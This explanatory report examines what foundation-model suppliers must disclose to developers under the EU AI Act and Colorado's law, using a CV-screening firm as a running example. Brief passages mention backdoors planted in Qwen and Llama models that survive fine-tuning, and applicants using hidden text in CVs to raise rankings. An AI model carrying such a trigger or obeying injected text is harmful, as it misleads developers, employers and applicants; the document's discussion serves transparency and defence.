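# What Foundation-Model Suppliers Should Tell the Developers Who Build on Their Models

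## What developers need to know about a model they did not build

A foundation model is a large AI model, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini or Llama, that a company trains on broad data, mostly text, images and computer code, so that people can build many different applications on it. Only a handful of companies have the data, computing power and staff to train the strongest ones, so most firms that sell AI products rent or download a model from another company. The supplier writes model documentation to tell these firms what went into the model, what it does well and badly, how it held up when testers attacked it, and which safeguards surround it.

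This supply chain has three main roles. The supplier develops the model and offers it to others. The developer builds an application on that model. The deployer uses the finished application in its work, as an employer uses a hiring tool. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the most detailed law on the subject, calls the supplier a "provider of a general-purpose AI model" and the developer a "downstream provider". Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, adds the fine-tuner, who trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, and notes that one large technology company may fill several of these roles at once.

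### How a model reaches a developer

Most developers use an API, an interface through which their software sends text to the supplier's servers and gets the model's answer back. They don't get a copy of the model. Cloud companies also resell this access. For example, developers can reach Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's own API or through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a round-up on a trade blog. Some suppliers instead publish the model's weights, the numbers set in training, so that developers can download them and run the model on their own machines.

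Downloaded weights stay the same until the developer replaces them, and the developer's engineers can inspect the model's internals as it runs. But the weights come without the training data or the filters and monitoring that a supplier runs around its own service. When a developer uses a model through an API, the supplier decides when to change or withdraw it. Suppliers announce some of these decisions. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic will not retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, and that the model rejects a tool setting that code for older Claude models may depend on. All eight models in TecAdmin's list for the month were closed and available only through an API, so a developer who wants the newest capabilities will often have to use one.

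### A firm that screens CVs

Suppose a small firm sells a CV-screening tool to employers but has no model of its own. For each application, its software sends the CV and the job description to a supplier's API, asks for a structured summary and a score, and shows the employer's recruiters a ranked shortlist. A recruiter then decides whom to interview. The supplier, the screening firm and the employer are separate companies, and the applicant has no contract with the supplier or the screening firm.

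The firm is invented, but its system is of the same kind as one that Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked on with a bank's software and compliance teams, in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. Their pipeline extracts the facts from a CV, encodes them as numbers, scores the match with the job, draws up a shortlist and leaves the final decision to staff. A single request to a language model can now do several of those steps at once, which is convenient but makes it much harder to show how any one score came about. The firm has to be able to show this because the AI Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use and makes the firm, not the supplier, responsible for proving that the finished tool complies.

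### How a model is made, and what testing cannot recover

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes the steps in developing a model in an order that still broadly holds. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, which OpenAI had already filtered to remove some of the content its usage rules forbid. In post-training, the supplier trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse some requests, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of which answers are better. Testing overlaps with post-training. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, spent the following months evaluating and attacking it with the help of more than 50 outside experts, and adjusted it based on the findings. Finally, the supplier puts safeguards around the model: classifiers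 that flag harmful content, monitoring of API traffic, and rules about what customers may do.

The screening firm has access only to the finished model. It can send ten thousand CVs through the API and study the scores, or change the name on a CV and see whether the score changes. These tests are worth doing, but they don't let the firm work out how the supplier built the model.

The origin of the training data is the clearest example of what developers need to know. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode from Anthropic's own technical report. Anthropic had accidentally trained the first version of Claude 4 on things that Claude 3 had made up, and the new model repeated them. An outside tester could have caught the false statements but could not have found their cause, and so would have had little idea which other answers to distrust.

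Such inheritance is common. Hong and colleagues traced by hand the datasets, benchmarks and other models that had fed into 15 families of foundation models, and recorded 2,778 links, some nine steps removed from the finished model. They worked from published documents, so the count leaves out whatever suppliers had not disclosed. Deliberate defects can be inherited too. Hong and colleagues cite researchers who planted backdoors, hidden triggers for bad behaviour, in Qwen and Llama models and found that the backdoors remained after fine-tuning. A test that does not include the trigger will not reveal the backdoor.

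If the questions of a public test were in a model's training text, the model may score well by recalling the answers rather than working them out. Engineers call such a test contaminated. Suppose the screening firm downloads a public set of CVs that experts have already graded, and the model agrees with the experts nine times in ten. The firm cannot tell whether the model judges CVs well or memorized the grades. It can mostly answer this question for its own tool by writing new CVs and repeating the test. But it cannot do the same for every score the supplier advertises, and those scores may be the reason it chose the model.

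Post-training has effects that a tester can see but not explain. If the model marks down a CV with a five-year gap, the cause may be the pre-training text, the preferences of the people who rated answers, or the developer's instructions to the model, and the developer can inspect only the last of these.

Developers need to know the conditions of a supplier's safety tests as well as the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes tests of the model as an agent, a program that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Anthropic ran them "without the additional safeguards we apply in production", so the results describe a different system from the one customers receive, and probably a less well-behaved one. Products built on the same model can also have different safeguards. The blogger thezvi explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's two newest products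 share an underlying model, but Mythos 5.2 has more permissive safeguards, chiefly in biology and cybersecurity.

Hong and colleagues class closed models as "dynamic", meaning that their owners can alter them after release. The model the firm tested in March may have changed by June. The firm can detect a change by rerunning a fixed set of CVs every week, but by then the change may have affected real applicants, and the rerun won't show whether the supplier changed the model or a filter in front of it.

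### What the screening firm cannot answer alone

Punzi and colleagues turned the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into a checklist of 94 items with 488 questions for companies that build recruitment software. Many of the questions concern the company's own choices, such as which CV formats it accepts. Others require information that only the model's supplier has. The table draws on their toolkit and on the gaps described above.

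| Question for the firm | What it can find out alone | What it needs from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Could the tool disadvantage applicants because of sex, origin or language? | Whether scores move when it changes those details in test CVs | What the training data covered, and which groups the supplier tested |
| Does the model cope with the CVs that employers will receive? | Results on its own sample | Known weak spots by language, format and length |
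| How does a score come about? | What its instructions ask for, and what happens when it deletes part of a CV | How the supplier shaped the model's judgements in post-training |
| Do the advertised test scores mean anything for this job? | Results on CVs that nobody has published | Whether the test questions were in the training data |
| Can an applicant trick the tool, for instance with hidden text? | Whether the tricks it thinks of succeed | Which attacks succeeded in the supplier's tests, and what now stops them |
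| What happens when the model changes? | That the scores have shifted, once they have | What will change, when, and how long the old version will remain |

The toolkit comes from academics working with a single bank, and Punzi and colleagues list trials with users as future work. It is good evidence of which facts a developer would need, but it can't show how often developers lack them. For two of their sample questions, on how the tool computes its score and on the limits of its data, they suggest the developer could offer the supplier's model card as evidence, so they rely heavily on a format from 2018.

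### Model cards and system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that whoever releases a trained model should attach a record of one or two pages. Its nine parts were basic details of the model, intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The proposal followed a series of failures in commercial systems that came to light only after the systems were in use, including face recognition that made far more errors on darker-skinned women. The core of the card was therefore results reported separately for each group of people, and for combinations such as age and sex.

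Mitchell and colleagues filled in two example cards. The first, for a smile detector, showed that when the detector labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than with other groups. The second was for a model that scores online comments for toxicity and is offered to developers through an API. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 performed far more evenly. They concluded that every release needs an updated card. They also accepted that suppliers with proprietary training data could disclose only basic facts about the groups in it, an allowance suppliers still rely on. They acknowledged that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it.

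Model cards became widely used, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 of them. But Mitchell and colleagues designed the format when a model usually did one job, such as detecting smiles. A foundation model has thousands of uses, and the supplier's list of intended uses may not include a developer's, such as CV screening. *EvalCards* (2025) adds that the template has no dedicated place for safety evaluations, which are central to testing a general-purpose model.

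Meta documented the whole product rather than the model alone. In *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), the company observed that similar image classifiers may flag harmful posts in one system and help choose what people see in another, so a card for the classifier alone misses most of what it does in practice. Meta's pilot system card described how Instagram ranks the posts in a person's feed. OpenAI credited both model cards and system cards as inspiration for its 2023 GPT-4 document, but that document describes the model's dangers and the company's attempts to reduce them. It is 60 pages long, according to *GPT-4*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 is similar, with sections on weapons-related knowledge, hacking skills, refusals, bias and the behaviour of agents. These cards can also change after publication. OpenAI published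 its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and six days later expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests.

Suppliers have published more pages about testing without disclosing more about how they make their models. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) traces OpenAI's documentation from a full research paper on GPT-3, to a GPT-4 report without details of architecture, dataset construction or training method, to scattered system cards, launch posts and model pages for the GPT-5 series. thezvi found that the training section of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 card did not differ meaningfully from those of earlier cards. Even a more candid system card would cover only the supplier's own system. OpenAI, for example, left customers' fine-tuning outside the scope of its GPT-4 card. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues that companies that integrate a model need to understand its risks in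 the system where they use it. Only the screening firm can write an account of those risks for its own system, drawing on the supplier's documents.

### Who reads the documentation

Mitchell and colleagues intended one short card to serve seven groups of readers, from engineers to the people affected by a model's output. That was optimistic even for a smile detector. It is hopeless for a foundation model, because developers, regulators and the public want different facts, and a supplier can trust them to different degrees.

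Developers must decide which model to use, for which tasks, and with what checks. They need specific information to do this, and they can sign a confidentiality agreement to get it, although some of them also compete with the supplier. Regulators must judge whether the supplier's account is true and its precautions adequate. They need details of the model's design and training that customers rarely see, and the law can require officials to keep those details secret.

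The public includes the applicant the tool ranked last, the author who suspects that her books are in the training data, and independent researchers. Suppliers cannot hold the public to secrecy, so whatever they publish also reaches attackers, a risk that Meta raised when it introduced its system card. The information they publish is therefore general. In the entry on public datasets in its *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, OpenAI names Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and describes the other sources as broad collections of text and images from third parties. The author learns that OpenAI used a web archive, but the screening firm still does not know whether the training data included any CVs in Portuguese.

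Developers have legal duties for products whose central component they cannot inspect. Punzi and colleagues expect this lack of information to weaken the position of employers and, ultimately, job applicants. Suppliers, however, fear that documentation will reveal trade secrets or help attackers. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* reports that OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it withheld the details of GPT-4.

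## What the EU AI Act makes suppliers hand over, and to whom

Article 53(1) of the AI Act requires every supplier of a foundation model to draw up technical documentation for the authorities (point a), information for developers (point b) and a public summary of the training content (point d). Suppliers write the summary on a template from the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them. They must also have a copyright policy (point c). Suppliers of the most powerful models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, have further duties under Article 55.

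EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 with a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, but did not change these duties. The European Commission's *Article 53* page labels every passage that the Omnibus changed, and the text as consolidated on 27 July has no such labels. According to National Law Review, the Omnibus mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which will apply to recruitment tools from 2 December 2027. The CV-screening firm has until then to prepare its own compliance file, but the supplier of any model released since August 2025 must already give it information.

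### What suppliers owe developers

Article 53(1)(b) requires suppliers to meet an open-ended test and cover a minimum list of items. Under the test, the information must give developers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to comply with their own obligations under the Act.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum information a supplier must hand over: the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it fits into, the rules on acceptable use, the release date, the licence, the architecture and number of parameters, the formats and maximum sizes of inputs and outputs, and the instructions and tools a developer needs to connect the model to other software. The supplier must also describe the data it used for training, testing and validation, including its type, provenance and curation. An engineer needs most of these facts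 to get the model running, but the list does not require the supplier to disclose anything the model does badly.

The open test requires suppliers to disclose more, and how much more depends on what the developer is building. A firm that makes a recipe app has few obligations under the Act, so it needs little from its supplier to meet them. The screening firm has to manage risks, check for bias and show that its tool is accurate, so its supplier has to tell it more.

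Suppliers can fairly object that they don't know what thousands of customers are building. Article 53(1)(b) also protects trade secrets, but has no rule for cases where the developer needs the secret information. Until December 2027, a supplier could also argue that the screening firm has no high-risk obligations yet, but the supplier would still have to explain the model's capabilities and limitations.

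The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that suppliers must provide this documentation without waiting for a request, but its description of the contents follows Annex XII and does not explain what would satisfy the open test.

### Who receives each item

Suppliers can show that they comply with Article 53 by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code published in July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) introduces the Model Documentation Form, a template that suppliers can use for all of this information. Crosses beside each item show who should receive it. Developers should get their items without asking. The AI Office must request its items and give a legal basis and a purpose, and national authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. The table follows the form, with some neighbouring rows merged.

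| Item on the Form | Developers | AI Office, on request | National authorities, on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of supplier, model and versions; release dates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier models that the supplier modified to make this one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proof that the model is authentic, such as a secure hash | No | Yes | Yes |
| Type of architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main design choices in the model, with reasons | No | Yes | Yes |
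| Number of parameters | Range | Figure | Range |
| Types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum input size | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum output size | Yes | No | No |
| Distribution channels | Those open to developers | Those in use, with level of access | Those in use, with level of access |
| Licence | Type | Link or copy | Link or copy |
| Other assets on offer, such as code or data | Yes | Yes | No |
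| Acceptable use policy; intended or prohibited uses; suitable or unsuitable systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integration instructions; required hardware and software | Yes | No | No |
| Training process and reasons for the main choices | No | Yes | Yes |
| Type of data and category of provenance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Curation methods | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the supplier obtained, selected and annotated data | No | Yes | Yes |
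| Amount of data | No | More precise figure | Rounder figure |
| Domains, regions and languages in the data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Methods for detecting unsuitable data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Methods for detecting bias in the data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training time and computation | No | Figures | Range; order of magnitude |
| Energy used in training; computation needed to run the model | No | Yes | Yes |

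Some of the items for developers have a recommended length. These lengths total about 1,100 words, roughly 800 of which cover what the model is for and how to connect it.

The firm learns from the Form what type of data the model was trained on (text, for example), where it came from (such as web crawling and user data), and how the supplier cleaned it. Only the authorities receive the row on languages and regions, so the firm still can't tell whether the training data included CVs in Portuguese. The firm may also see a tick beside "synthetic data", but the supplier names the models that generated it only to the authorities.

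Annex XII lists the number of parameters, but the Form gives developers only a range, the highest being anything above a trillion. Read literally, the annex requires more than this, but the firm loses little, since an exact parameter count would not help it predict how well the model ranks CVs. The amount of training data goes only to the authorities.

The firm loses more from not seeing the Form's row on bias. Oliver and Bommasani single out one reason for national authorities to request information, which is to judge a high-risk system built on another company's model. An authority examining the screening tool can therefore obtain the supplier's account of how it looked for bias in the training data, while the firm has to prove that the tool complies without having seen that account. Suppliers' worries about secrecy don't fully explain why developers aren't given this information, because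 everyone who receives information from the Form, including developers, has to keep it confidential.

### What the Form has no row for

Neither the Form in the Transparency Chapter nor the separate fillable version has a row for evaluation results, known limitations or the findings of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail or cause harm.

The rows on use come closest. A supplier need only describe either the uses it intends or the uses it prohibits, in about 200 words. If it prohibits using the model for hiring decisions, the firm can't tell whether the supplier found that the model judges applicants badly or its lawyers were being cautious.

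Even the authorities don't get test scores through the Form. Article 53(1)(a) includes "the results of its evaluation" in the technical documentation of every foundation model. Oliver and Bommasani explain that the Form covers Annex XII and Section 1 of Annex XI, the list for the authorities, while another chapter of the Code covers Section 2, which applies only to models with systemic risk. The supplier of a model without systemic risk could therefore complete every row of the Form without recording how well the model performed.

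Under the Code, developers can request additional information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act, and the supplier should normally answer within 14 days. This is only a partial remedy because it relies on developers to ask, and a small firm may not know that it can ask or what to ask for. As worded, Article 53(1)(b) requires the supplier's documentation to give developers an understanding of the model whether or not they ask for more.

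A supplier that sends a completed Form and waits for questions has more or less covered the minimum list, but it has probably not passed the open test for a hiring tool. Signing the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance either, as the Code's objectives state. The Commission could close the gap without a new law, since Article 53(6) lets it amend Annexes XI and XII as the technology develops.

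### Models with systemic risk

The Act's top tier normally covers models trained with at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A supplier can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite being above this threshold, and the Commission can add other models to the tier. Under *Article 55*, suppliers in this tier must evaluate their models, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect their models against cyberattack.

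The extra documentation comes under Section 2 of Annex XI, which the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) implements through one of its measures. Suppliers keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems as far as they know it, their evaluations, including strategies and results, and the safety measures. They give these to the AI Office on request and keep them for at least ten years after release.

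Suppliers also send the AI Office a Model Report, in which they justify treating the model's systemic risks as acceptable. They send it without being asked, normally by the day the model goes on sale, and without redactions unless national security laws require them. For their most capable models, suppliers update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed.

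The AI Office can therefore see how testers attacked the model and what happened. It can also ask how the supplier aligned the model (trained it to behave as people want). The Form's sample entry for the training process describes post-training on human preferences, and only the authorities receive that row.

Developers have to work with what suppliers publish. The Code asks for public summaries of Model Reports only if, and to the extent that, they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and suppliers may remove details that would weaken safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers to things like public health, security or fundamental rights. A summary that covers them may discuss weapons and hacking at length without mentioning whether a sentence hidden in a CV can raise an applicant's ranking. Some system cards go further, but a developer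 who needs findings that aren't published has to rely on the open-ended test in Article 53(1)(b).

### The exemption for open-source models

Article 53(2) exempts some open-source suppliers from documenting their models for authorities and developers. Lawmakers reasoned that a company that publishes a model's weights and architecture has already been open about it. These suppliers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission acknowledges in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data, which is why the summary remains compulsory.

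To qualify for the open-source exemption, a supplier must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. In the Commission's reading, a licence fails if it allows only research, or if it requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. A supplier also loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own website and charges for access or shows paid advertisements there. It may sell optional support and forbid uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights, provided the restriction is proportionate. No model with systemic risk qualifies, so suppliers of the largest open models cannot use the exemption.

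The supplier must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The Commission expects this information to include the model's capabilities and limitations. Exempt suppliers thus have to publish some information that the Form has no row for. If the screening firm downloads such a model, it can read about the limitations and inspect the weights, but Article 53(1)(b) does not entitle it to anything more.

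### When a developer becomes a supplier

A developer that modifies a foundation model can take on a supplier's duties. In the Commission's view, this happens only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the indicative threshold in its guidelines, the developer becomes a supplier if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

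Developers often don't know that figure, because the row for it on the Form goes only to the authorities. If a developer can't estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for other foundation models. The second threshold is based on 10²³ because the Commission generally treats a model that generates language as a foundation model above that level.

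Suppose the screening firm fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 100,000 CVs, each about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) long. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so one pass over the CVs needs about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ operations, or roughly 4 × 10¹⁹. Even the lower fixed threshold is about 800 times higher, so the firm would remain a developer.

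The fixed thresholds are usually stricter than a third of the supplier's actual training compute. If a supplier used 10²⁶ operations to train a model, a third of that is 3.3 × 10²⁵, ten times the substitute figure. A developer can therefore reach the threshold with less compute because the supplier kept its number secret. This affects few developers at present, as the Commission expects hardly any modifications to reach the threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

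Computation is also a crude measure of change. The firm could alter how a model ranks applicants with a tiny fraction of the computation set by the threshold. The Commission chose this measure because computation is reasonably easy to estimate, and says it may change its approach. The firm is still responsible for its finished tool if it stays below the threshold.

A developer that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification, including any new training data, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only that data. If the original model carried systemic risk, however, the developer must also notify the Commission and take on the duties of Article 55. When a developer fine-tunes a model through a supplier's API, the supplier may still control the weights, and the Commission treats that control as an important factor in deciding which company made the modification.

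Developers can also become suppliers without doing any training. If a supplier outside the EU clearly excludes the Union from the places where its model can be distributed or used, a firm that builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway counts as the model's provider. It would then owe documentation about a model it did not make. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them.

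### Dates for older models

Suppliers' duties began on 2 August 2025. For models already on the EU market by then, suppliers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine suppliers since August 2026, but the 2027 deadline still applies to these older models. It applies throughout a model's life, so a supplier that keeps updating an older model may still have until 2027 to comply.

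Suppliers of these models don't have to retrain them or make them unlearn material if this is impossible, if information about the training data no longer exists, or if recovering that information would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify such gaps in the copyright policy and the training summary. A screening firm that uses a model from early 2025 may therefore receive no documentation under Article 53(1)(b) until four months before its own high-risk duties begin, and some facts about the training data may never be available.

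### Colorado's version

Several US states have passed laws requiring the largest suppliers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Colorado regulates further down the supply chain, where companies use software to make decisions about people, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course*.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 never took effect. The state repealed it, and its replacement, signed on 14 May 2026, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 (Jones Walker, *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone*, 2026). A federal court order temporarily bars the state's attorney general from starting enforcement. The detailed rules were still in draft in late October. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked the state to delay the obligations until at least a year after it publishes the final rules (Crenshaw, *Comments on the Interim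 Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026).

The new law covers software that materially influences decisions in areas such as employment. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Second Take On AI Regulation*, a company that sells such software must tell the organisations that use it about its intended and known harmful uses, the categories of training data, its known limitations and risks, and how to monitor it and have a person review its results. It must also tell them about material updates within a reasonable time. In the running example, the screening firm would give this information to an employer in Colorado. Unlike Annex XII, the law explicitly lists known limitations.

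The law does much less for the screening firm itself. National Law Review's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* notes that sellers have to describe the training data only as far as they know it. The law also excludes tools that give consumers information and recommendations in natural language, if the tools are not intended for such decisions and their usage policy forbids that use. A foundation-model supplier may be able to stay outside the law by adopting such a policy. The screening firm would then have to warn employers about the limitations of a model whose supplier has no duty under Colorado law to explain them.

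## How the EU negotiators arrived at this division

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, contained no duties for suppliers of foundation models. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament each added their own. They reached a deal on one text on 8 December 2023 after trilogues, the closed meetings in which Parliament, Council and Commission negotiate a law's final wording. Official documents record the main positions, but for parts of October and November 2023 the public record consists of leaked drafts, press reports and the reactions of lobby groups.

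### A proposal written for narrower models

The Commission's proposal regulated AI by its use. It banned a few uses and set strict rules for companies that sold finished systems for high-risk uses, such as recruitment. It mentioned model suppliers in a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains a law without creating duties. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis written soon after the December deal, quotes the recital, under which companies that supply pre-trained models, among others, "should cooperate, as appropriate, with providers and users". According to the analysis, the Commission expected the builder of a high-risk system to obtain whatever information it needed, and mostly had in mind models trained for one task, such as classifying images.

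That assumption is fair for a firm that commissions a CV parser from a small software house and can write its needs into the contract, but not for one that clicks to accept a large supplier's standard terms.

The Council's presidency, which passes to another government every six months, drafts the Council's compromise texts. Slovenia's text explicitly excluded general-purpose AI in late 2021. France's text gave it a separate title the following spring, with a definition that also covered open-source software. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reports that the governments discussed the French text on 17 May 2022.

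### The Council's duty to inform, and the way out of it

EU governments agreed their position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Article 4b(5) of the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) would have required suppliers of general-purpose systems to cooperate with companies that built high-risk systems on them, and to give those companies the information they needed to comply with the Act. Suppliers could still have protected their trade secrets. They would also have had to meet the high-risk requirements themselves, which the Commission was to adapt for general-purpose systems within 18 months of the law's entry into force.

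The CV-screening firm could have benefited from Article 4b(5). The article listed no specific items, so a supplier couldn't meet its duty just by filling in a form. But the maker of a recipe app would have received nothing, because the duty covered only high-risk uses.

Article 4c exempted a supplier entirely from Article 4b if it excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions or information that came with its system. One line in the documentation could have ended the supplier's duty to inform the screening firm.

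The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI from London and Brussels, called this a legal loophole in *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023). It argued that well-resourced suppliers could use a standard disclaimer to pass their responsibilities to companies without the resources or access to deal with the risks. The Council had put limits on the clause. A supplier had to make the exclusion in good faith, could not rely on it if it had sufficient reason to think that customers might misuse the system, and had to act against misuse that it discovered. A supplier that courted makers of recruitment software would have struggled to meet those conditions. But somebody would have had to prove what the supplier knew, and the screening firm was badly placed to do so.

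The Council also left the details to implementing acts, which the Commission writes and the governments vote on. It said this would give member states the final say and let the rules reflect technical feasibility and market developments. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry's association, objected that the central question of what suppliers must do should be settled in the legislative process, given the possible consequences for companies. Bitkom agreed on that point with campaigners who wanted much stricter rules.

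### Parliament's public register

Parliament took longer to settle its position, so it could take ChatGPT into account. It adopted the position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to GALA (2023), a network of advertising lawyers. In one of the new recitals in *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the European Parliament argued that the workings of many AI systems are hard to understand and their outputs hard to trace back to specific inputs, which weakens accountability.

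Parliament regulated the model itself, regardless of what anyone built with it. Its definition of a foundation model, quoted in Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, covered models trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. Article 28b required suppliers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts and document the risks they could not remove. They also had to write technical documentation and intelligible instructions that would let developers comply with the Act. Suppliers of generative models also had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

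Annex VIII, Section C listed what every supplier had to enter in a public EU database. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) later based a compromise proposal on this annex and identified the items it had borrowed. They included a description of the model's capabilities and limitations, the reasonably foreseeable risks and the measures against them, and an explanation of any risk the supplier could not mitigate. Suppliers also had to report benchmark results and the computing resources used in training. The Ada Lovelace Institute's summary of the annex also lists the training data and the results of in-house audits.

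The screening firm could have read all this before choosing a supplier, without signing a contract or making a request. But the entries would probably have been as general as other public documentation, and might not have covered how the model handles CVs.

Parliament also tried to protect small developers in their contracts with large suppliers. Article 28a would have made unfair terms unenforceable when a company imposed them on a small firm or start-up in a contract for components of a high-risk system. One of its examples of an unfair term gave the stronger party the exclusive right to decide whether the documentation it had supplied met the contract. This protection might have helped the screening firm as much as another required disclosure, because a right to information is of little use if the supplier decides whether it has been met.

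### The case for putting duties upstream

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the negotiators to adopt Article 28b in full and then go further. It argued that errors in a foundation model can spread quickly to every application built on it, so they are cheapest to catch at the source. It proposed that independent auditors with access to the data examine each model before release, because studies had found that self-assessment and audits by contractors were less reliable. One good audit would also make compliance easier for the thousands of companies downstream. The institute compared foundation models to high-risk medical devices, which US regulators examine before patients use them.

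The analogy works better for safety than for documentation, because an auditor can establish that a model meets a standard without telling the screening firm how the model treats a five-year career gap. The institute also proposed a channel for API users to report serious risks and a rule letting people affected by an application find out which model it runs on. The rule would have helped job applicants, who otherwise cannot connect a bad score to a known problem in the model.

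Small technology companies had a commercial reason to want the same thing. Their association, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, worried as early as October 2022 that smaller firms would bear duties better suited to the original makers of the models, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. A year later the alliance still supported requirements for foundation models, as Stanford CRFM notes in its survey of the debate. DigitalEurope, an industry association whose members included suppliers of foundation models, opposed two levels of regulation, and the French supplier Mistral AI complained loudly about the burden of compliance. Industry was therefore divided, because companies that built on models wanted information that the makers of those models preferred not to be required to provide.

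### Three tiers and two replies

In October 2023 the Spanish presidency tried to combine the two positions. Its report for the trilogue of 24 October is known mainly from leaks and replies. One reply, the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), describes three tiers. All foundation models would have transparency duties. "Very capable" models, which the presidency proposed to identify by computing power, would have more. A third tier would cover general-purpose systems with very many business or retail users.

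For the first tier, the forum lists documentation of the model and the training process, benchmark evaluations, and the results of internal red-teaming. So at that stage, every supplier would have had to document what its own testers found when they attacked the model. The forum's summary doesn't make clear who would have been entitled to read this documentation.

Google answered with *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, a position paper for the negotiators. It mainly argued that the danger of an AI system depends on how people use it, so the Act should regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications. Google also wanted a code of practice for the most advanced models, and it made a good case that computing power is a poor proxy for risk. Two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ greatly in safety if only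 one supplier has cleaned its data and tested its model.

Google proposed that suppliers disclose their red-teaming methodology, processes and procedures "in lieu of requiring the sharing of red team results". It argued that wide disclosure of vulnerabilities could put European citizens and organisations at risk, and that the results were core proprietary data. It added that the field had no settled standards for what testers should look for, how much access they should have or how they should report a weakness. Without such standards, two suppliers' results may not be comparable, and the more diligent tester may appear to have the worse model.

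Google's argument against disclosure in general was weaker than its argument against publication. Its security concern was about wide disclosure, and a supplier can send findings to a customer under a confidentiality agreement, though whether even that is dangerous depends on the finding. Google also suggested judging models by their performance, as crash tests do for cars. It meant this as a way to decide which models deserved scrutiny, but the comparison doesn't fit well with its view of disclosure, because car buyers see crash-test results.

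The European AI Forum issued its reply with Lengoo, Nyonic and Aleph Alpha, a German supplier of foundation models. It also rejected the computing threshold, and it complained about bureaucracy, but it asked for more documentation than any official text did. Under its proposal, suppliers would record how they decided what data to collect, the model's risks, the training and fine-tuning data, their evaluation results, and information about the people involved in adapting the model through methods such as RLHF. They would also write a technical paper detailed enough to help others replicate the training, with configuration settings and logs.

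A supplier that published the model, the risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would then have no further obligations, subject to protection for its trade secrets. A closed supplier would have to submit to external red-teaming, send the results to the AI Office, accept regular audits and give developers information on the model, its risks and its responsible use.

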